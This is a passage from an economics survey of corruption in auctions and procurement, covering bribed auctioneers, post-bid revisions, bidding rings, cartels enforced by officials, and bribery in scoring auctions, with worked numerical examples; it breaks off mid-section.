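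Lengwiler and Wolfstetter nevertheless recommend a sealed second-price auction where corruption is a concern and open bidding is impractical, because corruption then needs more conspirators, and each one raises the risk of detection. The usual advice against cartels is to avoid second-price auctions, because a ring of bidders holds together more easily in them. An owner therefore has to decide whether the auctioneer or the bidders are the greater danger. An earlier working paper by Menezes and Monteiro finds that open bidding, where practical, protects the owner even from an auctioneer who can also approach the loser.

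### The worst case

All these results describe one equilibrium, in which the bidders are alike and follow the same rule. Van Beek and colleagues ask how much value the price cut could waste in the worst equilibrium. They measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total value that any allocation could create divided by the average value in the worst equilibrium. A price of 1 means that no value is lost, and a price of 2 means that the worst equilibrium wastes half the possible value.

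They use a very broad notion of equilibrium, called coarse correlated equilibrium. A device draws a set of bids at random, one for each bidder. The bidders know the odds but not the draw. Before the draw, each must choose between accepting whatever bid the device assigns and making a fixed bid of their own. The arrangement is an equilibrium if nobody gains by opting out. Ordinary equilibria are special cases, but the broader notion also allows bids to be coordinated in ways that independent bidders could not manage.

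If bidders may offer more than the object is worth to them, which economists call overbidding, the price of anarchy is at most

(1/γ) · e^(1/γ) / (e^(1/γ) − 1).

This comes to 1.58 when γ = 1 and 2.31 when γ = 1/2, and it grows without limit as γ approaches zero.

The proof uses the fact that payments are part of the total value, since the seller or the auctioneer receives whatever the winner pays. If the wrong bidder often wins, the right one must be facing high bids, or she would opt out and outbid them. The winner always pays at least a share γ of the winning bid, so high winning bids mean high payments, and total value cannot fall too far. A smaller γ weakens the bound because it lowers the minimum payment for a given bid.

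An example for γ = 1, the honest first-price auction, attains the bound. The object is worth 1 to the first bidder and nothing to the second. The device always assigns both the same bid. With probability 0.37 (that is, 1/e) that bid is zero and the second bidder gets the object, so 37% of the value is lost on average. Otherwise the bid is between 0 and 0.63, and the first bidder wins the tie. If she instead made a fixed bid of b in that range, she would win with probability 0.37/(1 − b) and earn 1 − b each time she won. Her expected profit would be 0.37, the same as from following the device, so she has no reason to opt out.

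Van Beek and colleagues say that a similar example makes the bound exact for every γ, but the example works only at γ = 1. At γ = 1/2 the device assigns two zero bids 57% of the time, and the first bidder earns 0.14 by following it. If she always bid slightly above zero instead, she would win in all those cases at almost no cost and earn about 0.57. The paper's calculation omits these cases. The formula is still a valid upper bound, but the example does not show that the waste can be as large as 2.31 implies.

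Without overbidding the ceilings are much lower. For a single object and two bidders they are as follows:

| Auctioneer's share γ | Overbidding allowed | No overbidding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| 0.34 | 3.1 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 |

When γ is small, the price of anarchy can be much higher if bidders can overbid. If nobody overbids, the bidder with the highest value can always win by bidding her full value. Since most of the price depends on the second bid, she then keeps at least a share 1 − γ of the difference between her value and the best rival bid. This guarantee limits the price of anarchy to 1/(1 − γ) for any number of bidders. Overbidding removes the guarantee because a low-value bidder can then make very high bids at little cost, as the winner mostly pays the other bid.

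These ceilings are consistent with the finding that the price cut wastes nothing, because that finding concerns the symmetric equilibrium, while the price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium for the worst combination of values. The wasteful equilibria also depend on an odd restriction, that bidders must decide whether to follow the device before they see the bids it assigns them. In the example, the first bidder would want to raise her bid whenever the device assigns her zero, but she has already committed. If bidders may respond to the bids they receive, the arrangement has to be a correlated equilibrium, not merely a coarse correlated one. Van Beek and colleagues prove that with a single object and no overbidding, every correlated equilibrium gives the object to the bidder who values it most, whatever the auctioneer's share.

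Not all of the waste is due to corruption. In the first row of the table, the auctioneer keeps the whole saving, so the bidders face the same choices as in an honest first-price auction, and the ceilings are already 1.58 and 1.23.

The bounds are more useful where the symmetric model does not apply, because the general ones also hold when bidders draw their private values from different distributions. For γ = 1/2 and no overbidding, the ceiling of 1/(1 − γ) is 2, so the auction achieves at least half the possible value. The actual loss is probably far less than half.

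Both the symmetric model and the worst-case bounds assume that the auctioneer deals only with winners. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter later called their 2000 analysis incomplete on this point, because an auctioneer who finds two close bids can often earn more by letting the second-highest bidder match the highest bid.

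## 2000 to 2005: letting one firm revise its bid, and why every price rises

In November 1999 Slovenia's state motorway company called for bids to dig a road tunnel of about a kilometre through the Trojane hill, and hired an engineering firm, DDC, as auctioneer. The firms handed in their prices on paper and on diskette, and a camera filmed the opening of the bids. According to Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's 2010 paper, the Italian firm Grassetto had bid 2,845 million tolars, and the Slovenian firm SCT had bid 2,945 million on a yellow diskette. When the auction committee announced the result, SCT had won with a bid of 2,764 million, and its diskette was now pink. SCT was excluded from the tender, but the prosecutor ended the investigation without finding out who had exchanged the bids.

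On paper the exchange saved the buyer 81 million tolars. This tender alone suggests that letting a chosen firm revise its bid hurts the honest rival and may even help the buyer. The buyer is harmed when firms know before they bid that a low price can be beaten after the bids are opened. In *Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions*, Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier (2005) worked out what firms would then bid.

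### The model

A buyer holds a first-price procurement auction and announces the highest price it will accept. Each firm knows its own cost but not its rivals', and submits a sealed price. An official opens the bids in private and tells every firm the lowest one. Each firm can then offer a bribe, up to a fixed limit. The official accepts the highest offer and lets that firm change its price to match the lowest bid, which wins it the contract. If several firms tie for the highest offer, the official picks one at random. Only the winner pays its bribe.

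Any firm may buy this favour, including the one that already has the lowest bid, which would pay to stop a rival from matching it. All the firms know in advance that the official sells the favour.

The model limits bribes because a small gift is less risky for the people involved than a large payment. Other economists disagree about when the firms offer bribes in the 2000 version. Burguet and Che say the firms do not compete in bribes at the same time as they bid, while Lengwiler and Wolfstetter describe them as submitting bribes and bids together. The order makes only a small difference to the example below, in which the bribes come second.

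### Why nobody undercuts

Suppose one firm can do a job for 60 and its only rival can do it for 65. The buyer will pay at most 100, and no bribe can exceed 2. For simplicity, the two firms know each other's costs.

In an honest auction the cheaper firm bids just under 65, which its rival cannot beat without losing money. The buyer pays about 65 and the cheaper firm makes a profit of about 5.

Suppose the official is corrupt and both firms quote 100. Either could pay a bribe of 2 and still make a large profit, so both offer 2 and the official picks one at random. The cheaper firm makes 38 half the time, an expected profit of 19. Its rival makes 33 half the time, an expected profit of 16.5.

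Suppose the cheaper firm now quotes 90. In an honest auction that would win the job, but here its rival can pay 2, match the 90, and still make 23. Both firms offer 2 again and the winner is again chosen at random, so the cheaper firm has only lowered the price it will receive if it wins. Its expected profit drops from 19 to 14.

To drive out its rival, the cheaper firm would have to quote less than 67, the price below which the rival cannot afford the full bribe. At a quote of 66, the rival can offer at most 1. The cheaper firm can offer slightly more and win for certain, but it keeps only about 5, far less than the 19 it expects at a price of 100. The rival has even less reason to quote a low price, because it cannot drive out the cheaper firm at any price that covers its own cost. Both firms therefore quote 100.

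| | Honest auction | One firm may revise |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 65 | 100 |
| Official receives | 0 | 2 |
| Cheaper firm expects | 5 | 19 |
| Rival expects | 0 | 16.5 |
| Average cost of the job | 60 | 62.5 |

A bribe of 2 costs the buyer 35. Compte and colleagues separate two effects. Firms that expect to pay a bribe add it to their prices, which by itself would raise the price from 65 to 67. The other 33 comes from the collapse of competition. Most of the buyer's loss becomes profit for the two firms, so neither has much reason to complain about the official.

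An ordinary cartel would also like to charge 100, but its members are tempted to cheat. If the two firms simply agreed to quote 100 and let chance decide the winner, the cheaper one could quote 99 and raise its expected profit from 20 to 39. The corrupt official removes that temptation by letting a rival match the 99, and the firms never need to meet or reach an agreement. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter interpret the official as a device for enforcing collusion. They compare the result with a cartel that the economists McAfee and McMillan described in 1992, whose members all make the same bid. Bidders who can pay one another have better ways of choosing a winner than chance.

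A post-bid price change is milder than a scheme in which the official will deal with any firm, because a firm still has to bid low to get the offer. In the other scheme, a low bid gives a firm no advantage.

### Where the result stops holding

High prices depend on the lower-cost firm preferring half of a large profit to all of a small one, so the buyer could bring prices down by setting a low enough ceiling. At a ceiling of 72, the lower-cost firm would expect to earn 5 from sharing, the same as it could earn by driving out its rival. At any lower ceiling it would compete, and the price would fall to 67 or less. But a buyer who knew the firms' costs well enough to choose such a ceiling would have little need for an auction.

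More bidders also help, but it takes many of them. Each additional firm reduces the cheaper firm's chance of being picked. If the added firms all have a cost of 65, the cheaper firm still expects a profit of 5.4 from quoting 100 when there are seven firms, but only 4.75 when there are eight, so it starts to undercut. A large cost advantage has the same effect. A firm with a cost of 60 would compete if its only rival's cost were above 79.

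The firms do not need to know each other's exact costs. Suppose both know only that costs lie between 60 and 65. A quote of 67 or more would not discourage the other firm, whatever its cost. A lower quote would earn the cheaper firm less than 7 even if it won every time, while sharing the job at 100 is still worth 19 to it. Undercutting would also earn the cheaper firm at most 7 if the firms had to submit their bribes along with their bids.

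The firms do need to be sure that the official is corrupt. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the official is honest and simply gives the job to the lowest bidder. By quoting 99 instead of 100, the cheaper firm loses 0.5 if the official is corrupt and gains 19 if the official is honest, so it comes out ahead on average. Its rival then has a similar reason to quote 98, and in this example the undercutting would continue until the price was close to 65. The model therefore fits places where everybody takes corruption for granted better than places where it is an occasional scandal.

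### When the wrong firm wins

In the example the more expensive firm wins half the time, which wastes 2.5 on average. This happens because bribes are limited to 2, which both firms can afford, so the official can't tell from the bribes which one can do the job more cheaply. As long as the ceiling is far enough above every firm's cost, all the firms offer the maximum bribe and the official in effect picks a winner at random. *Corruption And Competition In Public Market Auctions*, a working paper by Verdier, Compte and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2000), lists both consequences, high public spending and the wrong choice of firm.

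The waste would grow with the difference in costs until the lower-cost firm's advantage is big enough that it competes instead of sharing. In the example, the average waste cannot exceed 9.5, half the largest cost difference at which that firm still prefers to share.

### What if bribes are large?

Lengwiler and Wolfstetter (2005), in *Bid Rigging*, object to the limit on bribes. They accept that small bribes may be realistic in some settings, but point out that many cases have no such limit, and that corruption often happens only when the bribe is large enough to make up for the risk of detection. The evidence in the cases above is mixed. The bribes in the New York school scandal were about as small a share of the contracts' value as in the example.

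Much of the result holds without the limit. In their 2006 survey, Lengwiler and Wolfstetter consider an official who sells the favour to the highest briber and accepts any amount. Firms still quote the maximum price, and the buyer is no better off. But the firm with the lowest costs now wins, because it can afford the largest bribe, and the extra money goes to the official.

In the example, the firm with a cost of 65 would pay a bribe of up to 35 for a contract worth 100. The cheaper firm offers slightly more, wins, and keeps 5, as it would in an honest auction. The official receives 35. This is Beck and Maher's bribery game, except that the firms push the price up to the ceiling themselves instead of having it fixed in advance.

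A limit on bribes therefore mostly determines who gets the buyer's money. With a limit of 20, the buyer still pays 100. The official receives 20, the lower-cost firm expects 10 and its rival 7.5, and the higher-cost firm still wins half the time. An anti-corruption drive that stopped only large bribes would make the firms richer, would not help the buyer, and would replace an efficient choice of firm with a random one.

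The price increase does not depend on bribes being small, but the waste does, and so does the claim that the increase far exceeds the bribe. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an official who invites every firm to offer a bribe creates many witnesses who could go to the police. A cautious official would look at the bids first and approach only the most profitable partner. In a model where the official does this, the firms no longer all quote the maximum. The model of Compte and colleagues fits best where bribery is so routine that an official runs little risk by asking every firm for a bribe.

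### Other powers an official can sell

Compte and colleagues also discuss other kinds of official discretion, besides letting a firm change its bid, that can cancel the advantage of a low price. An official who cannot touch the bids might still be able to reject one on a technicality. If the cheaper firm quoted 90, its rival could pay to have that bid rejected and win at its own price of 100. This is worse than letting the rival revise its bid, because the rival does not have to match the lower price, so even a quote of 66 would no longer deter it.

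Some procurement rules let the official allow all the firms to revise their offers before the official opening, which looks fairer than letting only one do so. Lambert-Mogiliansky and Sonin (2006), in *Collusive Market Sharing and Corruption in Procurement*, study an auction of several contracts in which the official is willing to sell this decision. They find that the official's interest in collecting bribes is closely linked to the interests of a cartel. Suppose the firms have agreed to divide the contracts among themselves, and one of them bids low on a contract meant for another. If the official lets every firm revise its offer, the others can respond and the cheating firm gains little. The cartel therefore has a reason to pay for this protection, and the official has a reason to want a cartel, because the protection would be worth little to competing firms.

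Officials who write the selection criteria can also help a cartel. In *Fine-tailored for the Cartel* (Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok, 2008), two firms meet repeatedly in auctions judged on several criteria. The buyer's needs and each firm's costs change from one contract to the next, which normally makes it difficult for a cartel to agree on whose turn it is to win. With a corrupt official, the firms can simply take turns, whatever the buyer needs and whichever firm is cheaper, because the official can tailor the criteria to the firm whose turn it is.

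### Checking only one firm

Stopping every firm from bribing is difficult, particularly when some are foreign. Compte and colleagues therefore ask when controls on only some firms are enough to restore price competition.

In the example, the result depends on which firm the authorities check. If they check the cheaper firm, it cannot bribe and has to win on price. Its rival would pay a small bribe to match any quote above 65, so the cheaper firm quotes 65 and wins. The buyer pays the honest price and the official gets nothing, even though the authorities have not checked the rival or the official.

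If the authorities check the firm with the higher cost instead, they may achieve nothing. That firm cannot win, because its rival can match any price above 60, so it has no reason to quote less than 100 and the buyer may still pay 100. Compte and colleagues similarly find that handicapping the firm everyone expects to be the most efficient can break the collusion.

When firms do not know who is cheaper, checking either one is enough to bring the price down. Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 65, and only one firm can bribe. The honest firm wins only if the briber's cost is above the honest firm's quote. A quote of p therefore wins with probability (65 − p)/5 and earns p minus the honest firm's cost, so its best quote is halfway between its cost and 65, the same as in an honest auction against one rival. The price averages 63.75, compared with 63.33 in an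 honest auction and 100 when both firms can bribe. The briber still has an unfair advantage and sometimes wins with the higher cost, but the average waste is only about 0.2.

The same reasoning applies to new firms. In the original example, an honest newcomer with a cost of 58 would quote just under 60 and win, since neither of the others could afford to match it. A newcomer whose cost was known to be 70 would change nothing. The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), an issues paper for competition authorities, concludes from this model that limits on the size of bribes and tighter controls on officials are often ineffective. It describes restricting firms' ability to bribe and attracting firms without corrupt connections as more promising. The example shows why limits fail, and controls on officials fail in the same way if they make bribery riskier but leave every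 official willing to sell. Even a modest chance of meeting an honest official would matter a great deal.

The 1977 American ban on foreign bribery was a one-sided control. In this model, an American firm with lower costs could still have won by quoting its rival's cost. The US Commerce Department's count of contracts lost to bribery suggests that a low price was often not enough to win, perhaps because officials could also reject bids or shape the criteria.

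### Taking away the value of a revision

The buyer can also switch to a second-price auction. The firms in the example would then quote 60 and 65, and the cheaper one would receive 65. To take the job, its rival would have to revise its bid to below 60, and would then receive only 60 for work that costs it 65. The right to revise is therefore worthless, and nobody pays for it. This is another reason to follow Lengwiler and Wolfstetter's advice to prefer second-price or open auctions, although in a second-price auction the official can still bring the runner-up into the scheme.

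Where a sealed first-price auction is unavoidable, they warn that opening the bids in public does not make it safe, because the official can invite each firm to show its bid before sealing it, then destroy one envelope and substitute a revised bid. They suggest an electronic system with a logbook that records who submitted and who viewed each bid, and when, so that nobody can replace a bid without leaving a trace. Electronic copies alone are not enough, since somebody exchanged the diskette in the Slovenian tender despite a secure room and a camera.

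## 2004 to 2006: bidders who pay one another, and cartels that use the auctioneer

Firms can also keep prices high without an official's help by agreeing among themselves who will win. Economists call these firms a bidding ring, and most countries treat such agreements as a crime or an antitrust offence. A ring has to pick a winner and stop the other members from cheating, and it does much better if its members can pay one another. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compared rings that can make these payments with rings that cannot.

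### Rings with and without side payments

In an honest first-price auction with two bidders whose values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the seller receives 1/3 on average and each bidder earns 1/6. Suppose both bidders instead agree to bid the lowest price the seller will accept, here close to zero, and the seller picks the winner at random. The winner then values the object at 1/2 on average and pays almost nothing, so each bidder earns nearly 1/4 on average.

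McAfee and McMillan proved that, for a wide range of distributions, a ring without side payments can do no better than these identical bids. Its members would earn more if the object always went to the one with the highest value. But every member would claim a high value, and could prove it only by bidding more, which gives the extra money to the seller. In the example, using honest bidding to find the bidder with the higher value adds 1/6 to the total value but costs the bidders 1/3 in payments to the seller.

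A ring whose members can pay one another first holds its own auction, called a knockout. The winner then bids alone in the seller's auction, buys the object at the seller's minimum price, and splits the difference between the winning knockout bid and that price equally among the losers.

In the example, each bidder offers a third of their value in the knockout. If your rival does this, a bid of b beats hers with probability 3b. Raising your bid by a tiny amount ε makes you pay ε more whenever you would have won anyway, which costs 3bε on average. It also raises your chance of winning by 3ε. In those extra cases you gain v − b instead of receiving b from your rival, so you are better off by v − 2b. The two effects balance when 3b = 3(v − 2b), which gives b = v/3.

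With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the first bidder gets the object, pays the other 0.27 and keeps 0.53. The seller gets almost nothing, but the object still goes to the bidder who values it most. Whatever their value, each bidder expects to gain 1/6 more than in an honest auction, because they split the 1/3 that the seller would have received on average.

In *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel*, Asker examined over 1,700 knockout auctions held by a ring of stamp dealers and found that the ring's rules could send stamps to the wrong buyer. The dealers paid a loser more if that loser had bid more in the knockout, which gave everyone a reason to bid above their true value. The ring could then outbid an outsider who valued the stamps more.

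### Paying one rival to stay away

Two bidders can collude without the organisation a ring needs if one pays the other not to bid. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* (Eső and Schummer, 2002; journal version 2004) analyses this deal in a second-price auction where each of two bidders knows only their own value. Before the auction, one of them may offer the other a bribe to bid zero. If the other refuses, both bid their full values. Eső and Schummer assume that nobody breaks the deal, which is plausible because it is often easy to check whether somebody took part in an auction.

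Suppose first that the size of the bribe is fixed, as when a bidder offers a rival a car worth 0.2 to stay out of the auction. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder makes the offer if their value is above 0.235, and the rival accepts if theirs is below 0.788. A bidder with a value of 0.3 can therefore buy off one with a value of 0.75. The lower-value bidder wins about 15% of the time, and the average loss in value is 0.028.

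The offer reveals that the bidder making it has a value above 0.235. A rival with a value of 0.4 would therefore gain at most 0.165 by competing, and takes the car. A rival with a value of 0.788 would expect to gain exactly 0.2 in the auction, and is indifferent between competing and taking the car.

There is another equilibrium in which nobody offers a bribe, but it depends on the rival's odd belief that any offer comes from somebody who barely wants the object. Only rivals with values below 0.2 would then take the car, so it is not worth offering. Eső and Schummer object that a bidder who barely wants the object would lose money by giving up a car for it. If the car is worth 0.2, nobody with a value below 0.225 could gain from the offer even if every rival accepted. A rival who works this out accepts at any value up to 0.425. A high-value bidder would have paid 0.21 on average to beat those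 rivals in the auction, slightly more than the car is worth, so the offer is worth making. This argument fails for some distributions with many low values, and for those Eső and Schummer rely on a stronger restriction on what the rival may believe.

When the bidder can choose the size of the bribe, the rival can learn more from the offer. In the equilibrium that Eső and Schummer consider most plausible, a bidder with a value up to 2/3 offers half of it, and a bidder with a higher value offers 1/3. A rival who is offered 0.3 can therefore infer that the payer's value is 0.6. A rival with a value of 0.8 would gain only 0.2 in the auction and accepts the bribe, while one with a value of 0.95 would gain 0.35 and refuses.

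A rival who receives an offer b infers that the payer's value is 2b, and accepts if their own value is below 3b. The offer succeeds with probability 3b and leaves a payer with value v a profit of v − b, so the expected profit is 3b(v − b). This is highest at b = v/2, which is also the honest bid in Vickrey's first-price auction, but the bribe succeeds 1.5 times as often as that bid would win. An offer of 1/3 persuades every rival, so nobody offers more.

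The bidder with the lower value wins when that bidder makes the offer and the rival's value is not much higher. This happens in one auction in six. The average loss across all auctions is 0.019, about a ninth of the 1/6 that honest competition adds compared with choosing the winner by coin toss.

| Average amounts | Seller receives | Bidders keep | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest auction | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
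| Identical bids, random winner | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Knockout with side payments | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One bidder can bribe the other | 0.074 | 0.574 | 0.648 |

The bidder who receives the offer expects a profit of 0.33, while the one who makes it expects 0.24.

In earlier models of rings, there was no waste when the bidders were alike, because a neutral organiser maximised the ring's total profit. In Eső and Schummer's model, the bidder proposing the deal has a private value and maximises their own profit. The waste would presumably shrink if both bidders could make offers and haggle.

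### Why first-price auctions are harder for a ring

Members of a ring in a second-price auction have little reason to break their agreement. If the ring's chosen winner values the object at 0.8, she can bid 0.8 and still pay close to nothing, provided the others stay away. A member with a value of 0.6 who broke the agreement would have to pay 0.8 to win. In a first-price auction the chosen winner gains from the agreement only by bidding low, and then another member can easily outbid her.

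Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, proved that a ring unable to control its members' bids can end all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014), in *Auctions and Bid Rigging*, report a stronger 2011 result by Lopomo, Marx and Sun. If the ring in a first-price auction cannot control the bids and its side payments depend only on the values members report, no scheme gives the members more than honest competition would.

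A ring in a first-price auction also loses some of its gains to outsiders. Its chosen winner bids less than she would have without the ring, so an outsider who values the item less sometimes beats her.

A private bribe would also be harder to analyse in a first-price auction, because a rival who learned the payer's value from the offer and refused it would use that value to choose a bid. In a second-price auction, both bidders bid their full values after a refusal, whatever they have learned.

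Buyers use sealed first-price auctions for most large contracts, so a ring of contractors needs another way to stop its members from cheating, which a corrupt official can provide.

### Market sharing with the official as enforcer

In the market-sharing model of Lambert-Mogiliansky and Sonin, the official protects a cartel by selling the decision to let all firms revise their offers.

Suppose two firms can each do either of two contracts for 60, and the buyer will pay at most 100 for each. They agree to take one contract each at 100 and earn 40 apiece. One firm cheats by also bidding 99 on the other's contract, which would bring its profit to 79. The victim will now pay the official up to 40 to reopen the offers, as long as both firms then return to their agreed shares. The cheat will pay up to 39 to keep the offers closed. The victim can offer the larger bribe because the cheat had to cut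 the price to win the contract, which makes it worth less to the cheat than to the victim. A firm that foresees this has no reason to cheat.

Lambert-Mogiliansky and Sonin also find that, with corruption, collusion is more likely when firms are small relative to the market. The example suggests one reason. A firm with room for only one extra job can steal only one contract, but a firm big enough to steal a contract from each of three others would gain 117. No single victim would pay more than 40 to reopen the offers, so the victims would have to pool their bribes to stop it.

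Package bids can also help the cartel. A package bid is a single price for several contracts, and buyers allow it so that a firm can pass on the savings from doing neighbouring jobs at the same time. Suppose the cartel assigns two contracts to one firm, which offers them only as a package for 200. Another member with room for one more job cheats by bidding 99 for one of them. The buyer cannot combine that bid with half of the package, so it must either accept the package or leave the other contract without a supplier. If the firm had bid 100 on each contract separately, the cheat would have won the one it bid for.

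### Specifications tailored to the cartel

Cases in and around Paris prompted Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok to study officials who tailor the selection criteria to a cartel. In testimony that *Le Monde* published in 2000, J. C. Méry, whom they describe as a City Hall official, admitted that he had arranged collusion on most of the city's construction and maintenance contracts between 1985 and 1994. His methods included "measures to restrict competition and favor over-costly solutions". The firms' bribes financed political parties. In the neighbouring département of Yvelines, a court sentenced the head of the council to five years in prison for organising collusion between firms.

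A third case concerned the €4.3 billion reconstruction of the region's high schools and ended in a series of convictions. A judge said that the firms had earned returns of up to 16.3%, well above the competitive level. The original version of the paper, *Public markets tailored for the cartel* (Lambert-Mogiliansky and Kosenok, 2006), instead gives profits of 30% against a normal 5%, so the size of the excess is unclear. One Paris anti-corruption judge said that almost every large case of collusion in French procurement involved corruption, although such a judge would mostly see cases that involved both.

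In the model, a project has several features, and the buyer relies on the official to say how much each one matters. The official publishes weights for the features, and the firm with the highest weighted quality minus price wins. Each firm is good at providing at least one feature.

Suppose a school can have better heating and sound insulation, and each unit of either is worth 8 million to its users. One firm can provide q units of heating for 8q² million and q units of insulation for 16q² million. The other firm's costs are the reverse. If the scoring weights match the users' values, the heating specialist would offer half a unit of heating and a quarter of a unit of insulation, which is worth 6 million and costs 3 million. The insulation specialist can offer an equally good design at the same cost, so if the firms know each other's costs, competition drives the price down to 3 million.

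Now suppose the firms take turns, and the official helps the heating specialist by putting the whole weight of 16 on heating. The specialist's best design has one unit of heating and no extra insulation. It costs 8 and scores 16, so without a competing offer the firm can charge 16, although the design is worth only 8 to the school.

| Millions | Honest weights, competition | Honest weights, firms take turns | Tailored weights, firms take turns |
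|---|---|---|---|
| True worth of the design | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Cost to build | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Buyer pays | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Winner's profit before the bribe | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total value created | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In this example, an ordinary cartel that took turns would raise the price without wasting anything. Tailoring raises the cartel's profit from 3 to 8 and destroys the whole value of the project.

A corrupt official also spares the cartel from having to find out which firm has the lowest costs for each contract, when firms may lie about them. Hendricks and colleagues describe a solution by Athey and Bagwell, in which a firm that admits to high costs gets a larger share of later contracts. A cartel with a corrupt official does not need this. Whichever firm's turn it is, the official puts all the weight on something that firm does well, so the profit is always 8, and any firm that wins out of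 turn has obviously cheated.

The scheme depends on the firms meeting repeatedly. In a single auction with tailored weights, the other firm would offer half a unit of heating at cost, and the specialist could charge only 12. In the 2006 version, where the official can annul an auction if the bribe does not arrive, the firms compete for the official's choice of weights until the official gets the whole remaining profit of 4. In the later version, where the official cannot annul the auction, each firm would rather let its rival pay for the favour and then undercut it, so the official expects this and refuses to bias the criteria. When the firms take turns, they stop competing in bribes, and the bribe only has to make up for the official's risk of punishment.

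French law punishes favouritism equally whether the distortion is large or small, so the official in the model puts all the weight on a single feature. If the expected punishment grows with the distortion, the official tailors the weights only partly. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok acknowledge that real officials would probably hide the bias by giving some weight to several features. They also argue against the common advice to rotate officials between posts. They say rotation makes collusion more profitable, presumably because a permanent official could demand a larger share of the cartel's profits.

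### Paying rivals and paying officials

Burguet and Che contrast payments between firms, which tend to help the most efficient firm win, with bribes to the official, which tend to get in its way. Payments between firms help because, in a knockout, the firm with the most to gain can always offer the others enough to stand aside. A bribe instead distorts the official comparison, so its effect depends on what the official can distort. In the school example, no firm can bribe the official for a better school.

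The rule has exceptions on both sides. The stamp dealers pay one another and still sometimes pick the wrong winner, as do Eső and Schummer's bidders. When an official lets a single firm revise its bid in exchange for a bribe of unlimited size, the best firm wins, as in a knockout, but the official keeps the money that would have gone to the losers.

Collusion among suppliers can sometimes work against corruption. In *Cartels and Bribes*, by Burguet, Iossa and Spagnolo, honest suppliers can report a corrupt official, but reporting is costly and everyone benefits from it. If a report costs 5 and an honest official is worth 4 to each of two firms, neither reports alone, although together they would gain. Firms that cooperate on reporting also find it easier to collude on prices. Collusion in turn makes an honest official more valuable to them, because they have more profit to protect from bribes.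 A buyer may therefore have to choose between a cartel with an honest official and competing firms with a corrupt one.

Publicity creates a similar conflict. Vickrey wanted sellers to publish the terms of every sale so that agents could not cheat, but published bids let a ring check that its members have kept to their agreement. New York's transport department announced every bid and bidder in its highway auctions, which helped a group of Long Island firms detect cheating on their agreement, according to research that Hendricks and colleagues review. The OECD advises buyers to publish their procedures and give all firms the same information, but to be careful about how soon and in how much detail they reveal the bids.

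## 2004: bribes for a higher quality score

A cartel like the one that operated around Paris needs an official who will write the selection criteria to suit it. If the buyer cares about quality as well as price, a single firm needs only an evaluator who will rate its offer a little too highly. Nobody has to alter a bid, and the evaluator can defend the rating as a matter of judgement.

### How a scoring auction works

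In a scoring auction, each firm offers a quality and a price, and the buyer ranks the offers by a formula published in advance. In the simplest formula, the score is the quality's value to the buyer minus the price. The firm with the highest score wins the contract on the terms it offered. The economist Yeon-Koo Che worked out the standard theory of these auctions in *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993).

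Suppose a city wants a bridge and values each point of quality at 1 million. One firm can supply q points for q²/20 million, and a less efficient rival can supply them for q²/10 million. A firm that adds a point can raise its price by 1 million and keep the same score, so it keeps adding points as long as the next one costs less than 1 million. The more efficient firm therefore offers 10 points, which cost it 5 million, and its rival offers 5 points, which cost it 2.5 million. Neither choice depends on what the other firm does, so the two compete only on price.

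The weaker firm could give the city a gain of 2.5 million by selling at cost. The better firm matches that gain by asking 7.5 million for its 10 points, and it wins with a profit of 2.5 million.

Che showed that a buyer who doesn't know the firms' costs should understate how much it values quality. If the city counts each point as worth only 2/3 of a million, the better firm offers 6.67 points and wins at a price of 3.33 million. The bridge now creates 4.44 million of value after costs instead of 5 million, but the better firm's profit falls to 1.11 million and the city's net gain is 3.33 million. The lower weight reduces the firm's profit because its advantage is in supplying quality cheaply.

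All this assumes that somebody can measure quality honestly. Burguet and Che point out that a buyer of high-speed trains cares about reliability, safety and technical support, and needs an expert to judge them. In their 2004 model, bidders can bribe the expert for a higher quality score.

### Offers that beat each other in a circle

Each firm submits a quality, a price and a bribe at the same time. The evaluator can overstate one firm's quality by up to m, the manipulation power. For example, an evaluator cannot plausibly rate a conventional train above the newest French or German high-speed models, but can claim that one of those two suits the country better than the other.

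Either firm can offer a bribe, but only the winner pays, and each firm knows the other's costs. The evaluator gives the extra points to the firm that offers the larger bribe, if the points are enough to make that firm win. Otherwise the other firm wins, and the evaluator takes that firm's bribe.

Bribery does not change the quality a firm offers, because the false points are worth the same whatever the true quality. Suppose both firms offer a design worth 12 to the buyer. The design costs the better firm 4 and the weaker firm 5, so the efficiency advantage Δ is 1. With an honest evaluator, the better firm quotes 5 and makes a profit of 1.

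When firms compete only on price, the better firm wins. It also wins when they compete only in bribes, as in Beck and Maher's game. One might expect the same when they compete in both at once, but the combination has a flaw. Suppose m is 1, and consider three offers:

| Offer | Bribe | Price | Price minus bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| C | 1.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

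B beats A because it includes a larger bribe and its price is only 0.7 higher, which the evaluator's extra point can cover. C beats B for the same reason. But C loses to A, because its price is 1.4 higher and the evaluator can make up only 1, so there is no best offer.

The weaker firm can exploit this by choosing its bribe at random between 0 and 2 and charging barely more than its cost plus the bribe. If the better firm offers no bribe and a price of 4.5, it loses whenever its rival's bribe is below 0.5. If it offers a bribe of 0.5 and a price of 5, it beats those offers but loses when the rival's bribe is between 0.5 and 1. A different bribe only changes which of the rival's bribes beat it. The better firm could be sure of winning only by giving up its whole profit.

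### The equilibrium

In the equilibrium that Burguet and Che describe when m is above Δ/3, both firms choose their bribes at random, with every amount between 0 and 2m equally likely. Each then charges its cost plus its bribe plus a fixed margin. The margin is m + Δ/3 for the better firm and m − Δ/3 for the weaker one, or 1.33 and 0.67 in the example.

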